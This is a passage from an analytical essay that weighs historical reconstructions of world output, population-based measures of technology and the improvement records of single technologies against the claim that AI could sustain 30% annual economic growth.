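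In 1998, the economist Bradford DeLong had built a longer series, reaching back to one million BCE. He found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth was associated with about $1,165 more output per person. He then applied this relationship to earlier population growth to estimate earlier output per person. Roodman objected that the relationship came from a period when the earlier limits on incomes were ceasing to apply. DeLong's method also shows income rising from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison's later estimates show it falling from $467 to $453.

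DeLong also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by four to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman left out this adjustment because goods had improved before 1800 too, and he had no way to measure by how much.

In both series, output before 1500 is little more than population multiplied by a nearly constant income, so errors in population become errors in growth. Roodman reports one set of uncertainty ranges for population: plus or minus 5% in 1900, 25% in 1700, 75% in the year 1 and 100% in 10,000 BCE. An error within these ranges could account for an entire acceleration. In his series, output grew by 0.04% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and by 0.08% a year from then to 1500. If output in the year 1 was 75% higher than he estimated, growth would have been about 0.045% a year in both periods.

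Some countries have better records. The Maddison Project's figures for France are strong from 1280 onwards because historians have wages and prices from sources such as the accounts for work on Chartres Cathedral. French output per person was $1,853 in 1400 and $1,867 in 1820, in 2011 purchasing-power dollars.

### Growth by period

The table gives average yearly growth, calculated from Roodman's series.

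| Period | Total output | Population | Output per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 0.004% | 0.000% |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.003% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.05% | −0.003% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% | 0.27% | 0.04% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
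| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

Total output rose about 460-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1820, but output per person less than doubled. Growth in output per person became noticeable only in the nineteenth century. Growth in total output sped up much earlier and more gradually, though it also slowed for long periods. Total output grew by 0.13% a year in the last thousand years BCE, but only a third as fast in the next thousand.

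Davidson slightly oversimplifies when growth passed each threshold, dating 0.3% to around 1400 and 3% to shortly after 1900. In Roodman's series, growth first passed 0.3% in the eleventh century, then fell to zero or below for two centuries before recovering. It did not average more than 3% between any two dates until after 1950.

### Ten times faster, or three points faster

Davidson's argument from ratios treats a rise from 3% to 30% as one more tenfold step of a familiar kind.

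Jones rejected this because the ratio depends on an ancient growth rate that nobody knows. If the economy once grew by 0.03% a year, growth has since risen a hundredfold. If it once didn't grow at all, the ratio is infinite, and Jones asked whether that would mean infinite growth is possible. He considered the difference between the ancient and modern rates reliable, because growth started near zero and rose by about three percentage points whichever ancient rate one assumes, and nobody has ever seen it rise by thirty.

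Davidson granted that the ratio is sensitive and said he would rely on it less. But he asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600 arguing about whether growth could ever reach 3%. One points out that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%. The other replies that it has risen by only 0.3 percentage points, and that an economy doubling every 25 years would be crazy. The second economist sounds sensible but turns out to be wrong. Davidson thought this showed that nobody should dismiss 30% growth out of hand, though he did not think it proved such growth is possible.

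He also proposed counting an ancient growth rate only if it lasted for several consecutive doublings of world output, so that the ratio would not grow without bound.

Davidson's story does expose a weakness in Jones's measure. When growth rises by a large factor, the increase in percentage points is bigger than any before it, so someone who allowed only increases no larger than past ones would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution. The story is less useful for judging when growth will accelerate. Davidson picked 1600 knowing what came next, and even so the first economist would have waited about 350 years for 3% growth. An economist in the year 1 could have argued that growth had risen more than tenfold since 5000 BCE and might do so again. Growth then slowed for a thousand years, and the next tenfold rise was not complete until the nineteenth century.

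Davidson's rule excludes the 0.03% growth rate he starts from, because growth was close to that rate only between 5000 and 4000 BCE, when output rose by about 40%, or half a doubling. The longer period from 5000 BCE to 1400 CE does qualify, since output doubled between six and seven times, at an average of 0.07% a year. Output then doubled almost four times by 1913, at 0.5% a year, and nearly five times between 1913 and 2019, at 3.1%. Divided this way, history contains two accelerations, of about seven times and six times, which is fairly close to Davidson's picture. But growth kept changing between 1400 and 1913, from about 0.1% in the seventeenth century to 2.1% at the end of the period. If those five centuries were one long transition, there was a single acceleration of more than forty times. The rule therefore keeps the ratio between successive growth rates finite, but the size of that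 ratio still depends on how history is divided.

Income per person did not double in the twelve thousand years before 1820, so no growth rate from that period lasted for even one doubling, and the rule excludes them all. The argument from ratios therefore applies only to total output.

### Roodman's curve

Roodman fitted an equation to the whole history of total output. Without its random part and a very small term for depreciation, it is

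g = s × Y^B

where g is the growth rate, Y is gross world product, and s and B are constants that he estimated from the data. If B is zero, growth is constant. If B is positive, a bigger economy grows faster. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, from data starting in 10,000 BCE. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar range, 0.5 to 0.75, for DeLong's series.

With B at 0.55, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.47, so the next doubling takes about a third less time. Starting from 2019, the fitted curve has world output doubling in roughly 8 years, then in 5.5, then in 3.8. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 25 years, so output on the curve becomes infinite on a definite date. When Roodman included random shocks, such as plagues and wars, the median date was 2047. Davidson reports that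 in the same model the median first year of 30% growth is 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

Roodman takes the infinite output in his model as a sign that the equation stops applying at some point, perhaps because inventions take time to spread or because the economy runs short of natural resources. When he simulated a related model in which growth uses up those resources, output shot up and then collapsed.

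The model fits well in some respects. Most of the historical figures lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the paths it generates, and a statistical test firmly rejects constant growth. When Roodman shifted the ancient figures up and down by their full uncertainty ranges, the projected date of the explosion stayed between 2043 and 2050.

Recent growth is a bigger problem. For each year, the next table compares the growth rate that Roodman's estimates imply, given the size of the economy, with the growth that followed.

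| Starting year | Growth on the curve | Actual growth | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.04% | to 1000 |
| 1500 | 0.3% | 0.3% | to 1820 |
| 1870 | 0.7% | 2.1% | to 1913 |
| 1950 | 1.7% | 4.7% | to 1960 |
| 1970 | 2.9% | 3.8% | to 1980 |
| 1990 | 4.2% | 3.1% | to 2000 |
| 2010 | 6.2% | 3.6% | to 2019 |

Actual growth was well above the curve from the late nineteenth century until the 1970s and has been below it since. By 2019 the curve implied growth of more than 7% a year, but the world economy grew by about 3%. Doubling times have not shortened either. Output doubled in about 15 years from 1962, in 23 years from 1977 and in 19 years from 2000.

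Roodman ran a stricter test by fitting the model only to the data before each date and then comparing the next figure with the model's simulated paths. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the paths, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. The four figures from 1990 onwards were all low relative to the simulations. Errors that run in the same direction for a century suggest that the equation is missing something, and Roodman agrees that it cannot fully accommodate the Industrial Revolution.

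As growth has lagged, the predicted date of the explosion has moved later. Roodman's median date is 2031 using data up to 2000, and 2047 using data up to 2019. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date it would reach infinity. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

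The equation works much worse for output per person. When the equation is fitted to that series, its typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE, because income was flat for so long and then rose so suddenly.

### Hanson's eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson divides the same history into a few eras, each with its own constant growth rate. He used DeLong's series with different population estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE. He first tried a sum of several exponential curves, then a more flexible combination that lets one era replace another suddenly or gradually.

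| Era | Doubling time, added curves | Doubling time, flexible version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Hanson had no good interpretation of the 58-year era, which seemed to appear only because the change from farming to industry was so slow. He preferred the flexible version, in which farming replaces hunting quickly but industry replaces farming very gradually.

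In Hanson's preferred version, industry becomes the larger influence on growth only in 2020, when the world economy should be growing at about 5.5% a year on its way to more than 11%. Measured growth was between 3% and 4% in the decade before 2020. Adding DeLong's allowance for better goods, about 0.7 points a year, still leaves it below 5.5%. Like Roodman's curve, then, Hanson's preferred version implies faster recent growth than the world has had.

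Estimates for the hunting era are especially unreliable. Hanson took one of the era's two early population figures, half a million people, from the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the population density by the inhabited area in Weiss's own paper and got 9.65 million, more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE.

Each of these eras lasted for many doublings, so they satisfy Davidson's rule, but the ratios between their growth rates are far larger than ten. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson asked what would happen if the next era brought a similar jump, and in his preferred version the economy would double every one to three weeks. At two weeks per doubling, output would grow about 67 million-fold in a year. Jones had warned that reasoning from ratios could justify absurd growth rates, and here it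 does so even though no ancient rate is zero. By this reasoning, 30% a year would be a small acceleration compared with the earlier ones.

Hanson also estimated when the next era might begin by assuming that the industrial era would last as many doublings as an earlier one. His preferred version gave 1976 and 1996, which had both passed when he revised the paper in 2000. The simpler version gave 1963, 2032 and 2066, or 2162 if he included the growth of animal brains as an earlier era.

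### Garfinkel's criticism

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that growth rates rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, from the start of farming until the twentieth century. The claim comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

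He concluded that growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend. A single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well. When he fitted an equation like Roodman's to population growth up to 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value that would mean no acceleration. He added that the data are too poor to give this result much weight either.

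Garfinkel also finds it plausible that different things drove growth in different eras. Farmers could clear land, breed better crops and accumulate draught animals, which wandering hunters could not do to the same extent. Industrial societies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Some of the growth after 1500 may have been a fluke, since potatoes and maize from the Americas let the Old World feed many more people.

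The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data but argued that discarding the unreliable figures for the years 1 to 1500 removes only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. He added that the growth rate kept rising after 1500, when the data are better, which is hard to reconcile with a few eras of constant growth. He also argued that a model with several separate eras should fit better even if it is wrong, because it has more adjustable numbers. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would produce the same rise after 1500.

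Roodman objected more narrowly, in a comment on Garfinkel's essay, that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals one, as Kremer found, when any value above zero eventually leads to infinite output. He still found it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. He also noted that Hanson's eras don't avoid the explosion, because if each era is much faster than the last and lasts for a similar number of doublings, the one after next would begin within days.

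The history of the Industrial Revolution doesn't settle whether growth accelerated gradually or through distinct transitions. Jason Crawford of Roots of Progress argues for gradual acceleration because each advance depended on earlier ones. English royal documents mention the idea of a threshing machine in 1636, but farmers did not widely use one until the mid-1800s, when machine shops could make precise parts and railways could deliver the finished machines. This dependence explains well why progress leads to more progress, but one would also expect to see it during a single slow transition.

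Garfinkel's doubts about the early data seem right, but they weaken the case for Roodman's curve more than they support any particular alternative. The figures before 1500 are too uncertain to distinguish a smooth acceleration from one or two jumps. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the view that growth has accelerated, calls the fit reasonable but ambiguous.

### The steady American trend

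The United States has the best long record of growth near the technological frontier, and it shows no acceleration. Income per person there has grown 2% a year for about 150 years, with the Great Depression the only real interruption. Over that time incomes doubled about four times, while electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers came into use. If the growth rate of income per person rose with the size of the economy, as the growth rate of total output does on Roodman's curve, it should have increased several times over.

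The trend is less regular elsewhere. French output per person grew by 4.0% a year from 1950 to 1973, while France was catching up with the United States, and by 1.3% a year from 1973 to 2019.

Economists can explain accelerating growth more easily than steady growth. Roodman points out that standard models produce a constant rate only when the modeller builds it in, for example by assuming a fixed rate of population growth. But American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person barely changed. He therefore doesn't rule out that the steady period is a pause of a century or two. Davidson argues, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* and elsewhere, that the feedback loop between ideas, output and population broke around 1880. If he is right, the steady trend shows how the economy grows without the loop,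 and is weak evidence about how it would grow if AI restored it.

### Two accelerations

The reconstructions since 10,000 BCE contain at most two clear accelerations of total output, one with farming and one with industry. These can't be averaged as if they were separate trials, because there has been only one world economy since 1500, and industry spread from one region of it.

Christiano suggests treating accelerations as random events with a fixed chance of occurring in each doubling of output. Output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BCE, and at 3% a year it would double about three more times by 2100. Two accelerations in 15 doublings would then give about a one-in-three chance of another this century. If the chance is instead fixed per year, two accelerations in 12,000 years give a chance of about 1%. The choice between doublings and years affects the estimate more than anything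 in the data. Christiano's choice is reasonable if a larger economy produces more inventions, but he thinks the decades of slowing growth should lower the estimate.

Even the higher figure is only the chance of some acceleration, which could be a rise in world growth from 3% to 6%. That would be historic but still far below 30%. The sizes of past accelerations don't help much, since they range from a factor of about six to about 250 depending on where one draws the boundaries. Output per person has accelerated only once, from almost no growth to about 2% a year. We can infer from this that growth rates can change permanently, but not how large such changes tend to be.

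## Population as a record of technology

Output per person less than doubled between 10,000 BCE and 1820, even though technology improved. Roots of Progress lists metalworking, glass blowing, the plough, the loom, the watermill, writing and printing among the inventions of the farming era. These inventions mostly allowed the population to grow and did little to make the average person richer. Economists call such an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who described it in 1798.

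### How better methods turn into more people

Suppose the farmers of a region adopt a better plough. Each family harvests more from the same land, so incomes rise. Parents who eat better have more children, and fewer of the children die. The population grows but the land doesn't, so each family has less of it and the harvest per person falls. This continues until income is back at its old level, where births only just replace deaths, but the region now has more people.

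Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, writes the relationship in a form equivalent to

income per person = A / p^s

where A is the level of technology, p is population and s is land's share of output, roughly the part that goes to landowners. He calls one third a "generous" estimate of s for poor farming societies, because landlords usually took less than half of a sharecropper's harvest and because even very poor people do some work other than farming. With s at one third, doubling A doubles income at first. Population then has to grow eightfold to bring income back down, since the cube root of eight is two.

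Income can settle above the edge of starvation. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) presents a model in which long-run income equals the cost of raising a child divided by the fraction of income that parents spend on children. Technology does not appear in that formula, so it has no lasting effect on income. A lower cost of raising a child reduces income in the long run.

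Farming may have increased population while lowering income per person. DeLong (2026), in *Theories of Economic History III*, guesses that hunter-gatherers lived on the equivalent of about $1,600 a year and early farmers on about $1,200. Farmers were shorter and less well nourished, but they no longer had to carry infants ten miles a day, so more babies survived and land became scarce. If income per person were used to measure technology, the invention of farming would count as a decline of a quarter.

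This mechanism stopped working when technology began to improve faster than population could grow. Hanson therefore considers population a reasonable guide to human abilities for most of history, but not for the last century or so.

Davidson called the Malthusian argument a minor point when he raised it against Jones's comparison. Jones accepted it, but neither estimated how much difference it makes. An estimate requires evidence that population followed technology and a rule for converting extra people into technological progress.

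### Two tests

Kremer's theory adds a second assumption to the Malthusian one. An invention takes the same effort to make however many people use it, and each person has the same chance of making one, so a larger population should improve its technology faster. Since technology limits population, population should then grow at a rate proportional to its size.

Kremer compared the size of the world's population with its subsequent growth in 37 periods since one million BCE. Population grew about half a percentage point a year faster for each additional billion people, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Garfinkel's criticisms of the early population figures apply to this test. The test also provides little evidence that population followed technology because, as Ashraf and Galor point out, Kremer assumed that it did.

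Kremer's other test is more direct. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world and nearly ended contact between them. If larger populations invent more, the biggest region should have advanced furthest by the time Columbus reconnected the Old World and the Americas.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
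| --- | --- | --- |
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 |

The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the Australians' boomerangs, spear-throwers and methods of making fire, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size had no effect on technology, the four regions whose people survived would rank in order of size by chance one time in 24, and all five would do so one time in 120.

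There are only five regions, and the model fits their ranking better than their densities. Tasmania may have been more crowded than Australia, which Kremer attributes to Australia's deserts. When he set the model's one free parameter to match the Old World, the model predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure. The regions also differed in how many of their wild plants and animals people could domesticate, which might explain the ranking even if population had no effect on invention. The direction of cause matters little for judging Jones's comparison, however, which requires only that places with better technology generally supported more people per square kilometre.

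Ashraf and Galor tested the Malthusian prediction that better technology made countries more crowded but not richer, using the territories of modern countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Their proxy for technology was the time since most people in each territory took up farming, because an early start gave a society longer to develop writing, metalwork and transport. They also measured how suitable the land was for crops. The table gives their estimates for 1500, after allowing for latitude, access to water and differences between continents.

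| A 1% increase in | Change in population density | Change in income per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years since farming began | 1.34% | 0.16% |
| Land productivity | 0.58% | 0.04% |

Both effects on income are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates cover only the 31 countries with income figures. Density figures are available for 147 countries, and across those a farming history 1% longer goes with a population about 1.1% denser. Something else, such as better education, might have caused both early farming and dense settlement. To address this, Ashraf and Galor isolated the differences in farming dates that came from the number of domesticable wild species nearby. The estimated effect on density then rose to 2.1%, in a sample of 96 countries. They also tried scores for the technology archaeologists have found in each territory. In the year 1000, better scores went with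 much denser populations and had no detectable relationship with income.

The income result is the weaker half of the test. With so few countries, an effect of 0.4% would still be compatible with the data. The income figures are Maddison's and may be partly based on an assumption that everyone was about equally poor. Ashraf and Galor gave less weight to countries with identical figures and found much the same, but reweighting doesn't make guessed figures more accurate. The population data have a similar problem. Their main source is the McEvedy and Jones atlas, which Kremer also used. Ashraf and Galor repeated the test with Maddison's population estimates, but according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Maddison relied heavily on the same atlas for the period before 1500.

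Together the two tests are decent evidence that population carries information about early technology, but neither shows how much technological progress a doubling of population represents.

### Income times the square root of population

DeLong, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, proposes a rule:

technology = income per person × √population

DeLong sets his index of technology at 1 in 1870. The index doubles if income per person doubles while population stays the same, or if population quadruples while income per person stays the same. The growth rate of technology is therefore the growth rate of income per person plus half the growth rate of population. DeLong's *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"* gives a typical case from before 1500, in which technology improved by about 5% a century and population growth of about 10% a century was enough to keep income per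 person from rising.

The square root is a compromise between two positions DeLong rejects. If population didn't count at all, the number of people sharing the same land and resources would make no difference. If it counted fully, the index would equal total output, which would imply that an extra worker produces nothing unless technology improves. He asks anyone who objects "do you have a better idea?" and does not defend the exact exponent of one half.

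Kremer's equation can be rearranged to make technology equal to income per person times population raised to the power of land's share of output, which suggests using that share as the exponent in DeLong's formula. One half is then too high, since Kremer thought even one third was a generous estimate of land's share. The exponent is lower still if farmers also use tools, animals and buildings. In Kremer's example, labour receives 60% of output, land 10% and capital 30%. If capital grows in step with output, the exponent is one seventh.

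These are DeLong's values:

| Year | Index of technology | Growth per year until the next date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48,000 BCE | 0.028 | 0.002% |
| 8000 BCE | 0.062 | 0.005% |
| 3000 BCE | 0.081 | 0.03% |
| 1000 BCE | 0.147 | 0.06% |
| 150 CE | 0.29 | 0.007% |
| 800 | 0.31 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 0.46 | 0.17% |
| 1770 | 0.71 | 0.33% |
| 1870 | 1.0 | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 27.1 | |

### The comparison with population included

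With a constant population, 25 years of 30% growth would multiply income and the index by 706. The index has risen about 440-fold since 8000 BCE and about 970-fold since 48,000 BCE. On this measure, those 25 years would bring roughly as much progress as all of history, whereas Jones put it at ten times as much.

The answer no longer depends much on whether one divides the multiples or counts doublings. Dividing gives 1.6 histories if history starts in 8000 BCE and 0.7 if it starts in 48,000 BCE, while counting doublings gives 1.1 and 0.95. Comparing absolute gains still gives about 700. Davidson's point is therefore more important than he suggested when he called it minor.

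The claim that the world could repeat all of the index's growth since 8000 BCE in 25 years is still extraordinary. Including population makes the required progress smaller relative to the past, but the index would have to grow about 14 times as fast as it has since 1870. More than half of its doublings came after 1870, and at 30% a year the world would repeat those in less than 13 years.

DeLong's index measures the technology that people around the world use, whereas Jones meant the technological frontier. American output per person is about 3.5 times the world average. If every country produced as much per person as the United States, the index would have risen about 1,500-fold since 8000 BCE, and 25 years of 30% growth would produce 0.9 times as many doublings as that entire rise.

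The choice of exponent affects the index more. An earlier table by DeLong gives the figures behind the index. Income per person rose tenfold, from $1,200 in 8000 BCE to $12,000 in 2020, while population rose 1,560-fold, from 5 million to 7.8 billion. The next table combines these increases using different exponents.

| Exponent on population | Rise since 8000 BCE | Histories in 25 years, by doublings | Histories in 25 years, by division |
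| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (income only) | 10-fold | 2.8 | 71 |
| 1/7 (Kremer's example with capital) | 29-fold | 2.0 | 25 |
| 1/3 (Kremer's generous land share) | 116-fold | 1.4 | 6 |
| 1/2 (DeLong) | 395-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1 (total output) | 15,600-fold | 0.7 | 0.05 |

The exponents with the best theoretical support, one third and below, give at least 1.4 histories, measured in doublings, so "one whole history" is a fairly favourable reading for the forecast. By Jones's method of division, an exponent of about a quarter would reproduce his factor of ten. This is partly because DeLong puts incomes in 8000 BCE well above the survival floor. If people had lived at that floor, income would have risen about 40-fold since then, and DeLong's exponent would give 0.9 of a history.

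### How much the early values can bear

DeLong calls his figures guesses, and they differ between versions. His earlier table gave the index as 0.011 for 48,000 BCE, less than half the figure in the current version. It also gave 27 for 2020, although the incomes and populations in the same table imply about 22.6. That table put the population in 3000 BCE at 15 million, while DeLong's 2026 lecture put it at 45 million, a number he thinks could be wrong by a factor of two. The published index shows technology rising by about 40% between 1770 and 1870, but DeLong (2026), in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, puts the rise at 80% for almost the same century.

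Most of these revisions change the count of doublings only slightly. The index uses the square root of population, so a twofold error in population shifts it by only half a doubling, out of about nine since 8000 BCE.

The exception is the very beginning. DeLong's index starts at 0.003 in 73,000 BCE, which would make the rise to the present about 9,000-fold. In his lecture, he estimates that perhaps 400,000 people were alive in our ancestral groups at a similar date, but he calculates technological growth from the 5,000 who supplied most of our ancestry. Using the larger number would raise the index's starting value ninefold, which is a good reason to begin the comparison later.

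Equal percentage gains may not have mattered equally. DeLong accepts that before 1500 smaller improvements in productivity had larger effects on how people organised their societies. He divides history into ages, starting a new one at each rise of about 41% in the index before 1500 and at each rough doubling after that. History since 8000 BCE contains about 12 of these steps, and 25 years of 30% growth would add nine and a half more.

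### What the index leaves out

The index covers what DeLong calls necessities and conveniences, and the methods of working with nature and with one another that produce them. It omits luxuries, by which he means things nobody could have had before at any price. It also omits culture and the technologies of domination that let some people take what others produce. He has found no defensible way to quantify these, and the value for domination might well be negative.

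DeLong estimates that people today are about 16 times as rich as their preindustrial ancestors in necessities and conveniences. In a rough calculation, he multiplies this by 10 for the greater variety of goods and by 4 for longer lives. That makes people today 640 times as rich, though he wonders what such a number could mean. The additional factor of 40 is a little over five doublings. If the index included it, history since 8000 BCE would contain about 14 doublings, and 25 years of 30% growth in measured output would equal only two-thirds of them. But those 25 years would presumably also bring new goods and longer lives, which a fair comparison would have to count.

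## The records of single technologies

Several technologies have improved by more than 30% a year for 25 years, and all of them handle information. Improvement here means how much more of a service a dollar buys, after inflation. At 30% a year, a dollar buys about 706 times as much after 25 years, the same multiple as income in Jones's comparison. These records don't depend on a survival floor or on guesses about ancient incomes, but each covers only a small part of what people produce.

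### Computing

William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected the speeds and costs of 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person calculating by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds and multiplies two in about 80. He rated early machines by their addition times and later ones by standard tests made up of harder tasks. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion.

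Almost all of this happened after about 1945. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times better than a skilled clerk, and Nordhaus thinks that until then computing had improved about as fast as the rest of the economy. From 1945 to 2006 it improved by an average of 57% a year. (He reports this as a logarithmic rate of 45%.) At that pace, a dollar buys 77,000 times as much computing after 25 years. Even in the slowest 25 years after 1945, from 1960 to 1985, the gain was about 2,700-fold.

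Progress has been less even since then. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to 2022 for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in most computers. The cost of computation fell about 100-fold between 2000 and 2022, whereas a 30% annual rise in computation per dollar would have cut it about 320-fold. They also found that performance per dollar rose about 70-fold between 2006 and 2022, or close to 30% a year, for GPUs, chips designed for video that now run most AI systems. For AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, estimates a rise of 49% a year. Nearly all the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of chips. The estimate uses peak speeds from manufacturers' data sheets, and actual gains depend on the software and the task.

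| Period | Type of computing | Improvement per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945–1955 | All computers | 57% |
| 1955–1965 | All computers | 53% |
| 1965–1975 | All computers | 44% |
| 1975–1985 | All computers | 24% |
| 1985–1995 | All computers | 110% |
| 1995–2006 | All computers | 84% |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs | 23% |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs | 3% |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 39% |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 21% |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips | 49% |

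The cost of using AI has fallen much faster than the cost of the chips. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Three or four years at that rate would bring a 706-fold gain, which would take 25 years at 30% annual growth. But language models are too new for anyone to know whether such a rate can last 25 years.

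### Solar cells, DNA sequencing and 64 others

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assembled cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, power plants, household appliances, foods and computer parts. Five of them improved by more than 30% a year. The next table lists those five, plus solar modules and Nordhaus's figure for electricity. The multiples for the first five are approximate, because they were calculated by applying each technology's average rate to the length of its record.

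| Technology | Years covered | Improvement per year | Total multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA sequencing | 12 | 132% | 24,000 |
| Hard disks | 19 | 79% | 60,000 |
| Transistors | 37 | 65% | 100 million |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36 | 57% | 10 million |
| Laser diodes | 12 | 43% | 75 |
| Solar modules | 57 | 15% | 2,330 |
| Electricity, relative to wages | 50 | 6% | 20 |

Transistors and memory meet the test of 30% annual growth for 25 years, but they are hardly independent of computing, since computers are made from them. Hard disks and DNA sequencing took less than 25 years to improve more than 706-fold, which is roughly the total gain from 25 years of growth at 30%. Progress in DNA sequencing was the least steady of the four, with variation in the yearly changes about as large as the average rate.

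Solar modules are a famous success, but they improved by less than 30% a year on average. A watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. If the capacity a dollar buys had grown by 30% a year, that fall would have taken 30 years instead of 57. From 1980 onwards, the cost fell by only about 10% a year.

Most of the other technologies improved much more slowly. The sixth fastest was polyester fibre, at about 13% a year, and the median for all 66 was about 6%. Thirteen showed no statistically significant improvement. Coal costs about the same as in 1890, after inflation, and nuclear electricity has become two or three times more expensive. Some of these records understate progress because they don't adjust for quality. Television sets, for example, improved greatly while their prices fell.

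Fast progress also tends to stop. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) lists 23 periods of progress in 11 records of technical performance. The periods lasted from 5 to 78 years, with an average of 20. This is only weak evidence about how long a typical period lasts, because the page collects examples of progress stopping and AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye.

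### The typical rate across all technologies

Farmer and Lafond used whatever records they could find, so their 66 technologies may not be typical. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee of MIT tried to cover nearly everything that people patent. They sorted American patents into 1,757 technologies, each serving one function using one body of scientific knowledge.

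Researchers have measured long-run performance for only about 30 technologies. In those, the rate of improvement is related to how central the patents are in the citation network, which roughly means how much later inventions build on them. Singh and his colleagues used the average centrality of the patents in each of the 1,757 technologies to predict its rate of improvement. The predicted rates range from 2% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 216%, for a type of system for exchanging information, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. The number of patents in a field was not a strong indicator of how fast it improves.

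The average rate is 19% a year, but a few very fast technologies raise it. More than 60% of technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year, and about 83% by less than 25%. Only 201, or 11%, improve by more than 36.5%, the rate the method predicts for computer chips, and most of those are software and algorithms. The share above 30% must therefore be between 11% and 17%. Fitting a lognormal curve, a standard shape for such lopsided data, to these figures gives a share of about 14% and a median improvement rate of about 6% a year.

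Nearly all of these rates are predictions rather than measurements. Most of the fastest are for software, where researchers have rarely measured performance over long periods, so an individual rate of 216% is not very reliable. The finding that most technologies improve slowly is more secure, because the measured records in Farmer and Lafond's collection follow the same pattern.

If economic growth equalled the average improvement across technologies, output per person would already be growing by 19% a year. In the United States it grows by about 2%, partly because people spend most of their money on things that improve slowly, including many services that have few patents. Also, a technical gain is rarely worth as much as its size suggests. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but people's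 productivity has not risen as much because slower tasks hold them back.

For total output to grow by 30% a year, about half of all spending would have to go to goods that improve as fast as computing did after 1945, by an average of 57% a year. This assumes that output of everything else grows by 2% a year. The fast-improving goods would also have to keep their share of spending for 25 years while their prices collapsed, so people would have to keep finding uses for enormously larger quantities of them.

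### The price of light

Official output figures may understate past progress. Nordhaus (1994) tested this with lighting in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* Most of what people buy today did not exist in 1800, which makes prices hard to compare, but light is the same whether it comes from a candle or a fluorescent tube.

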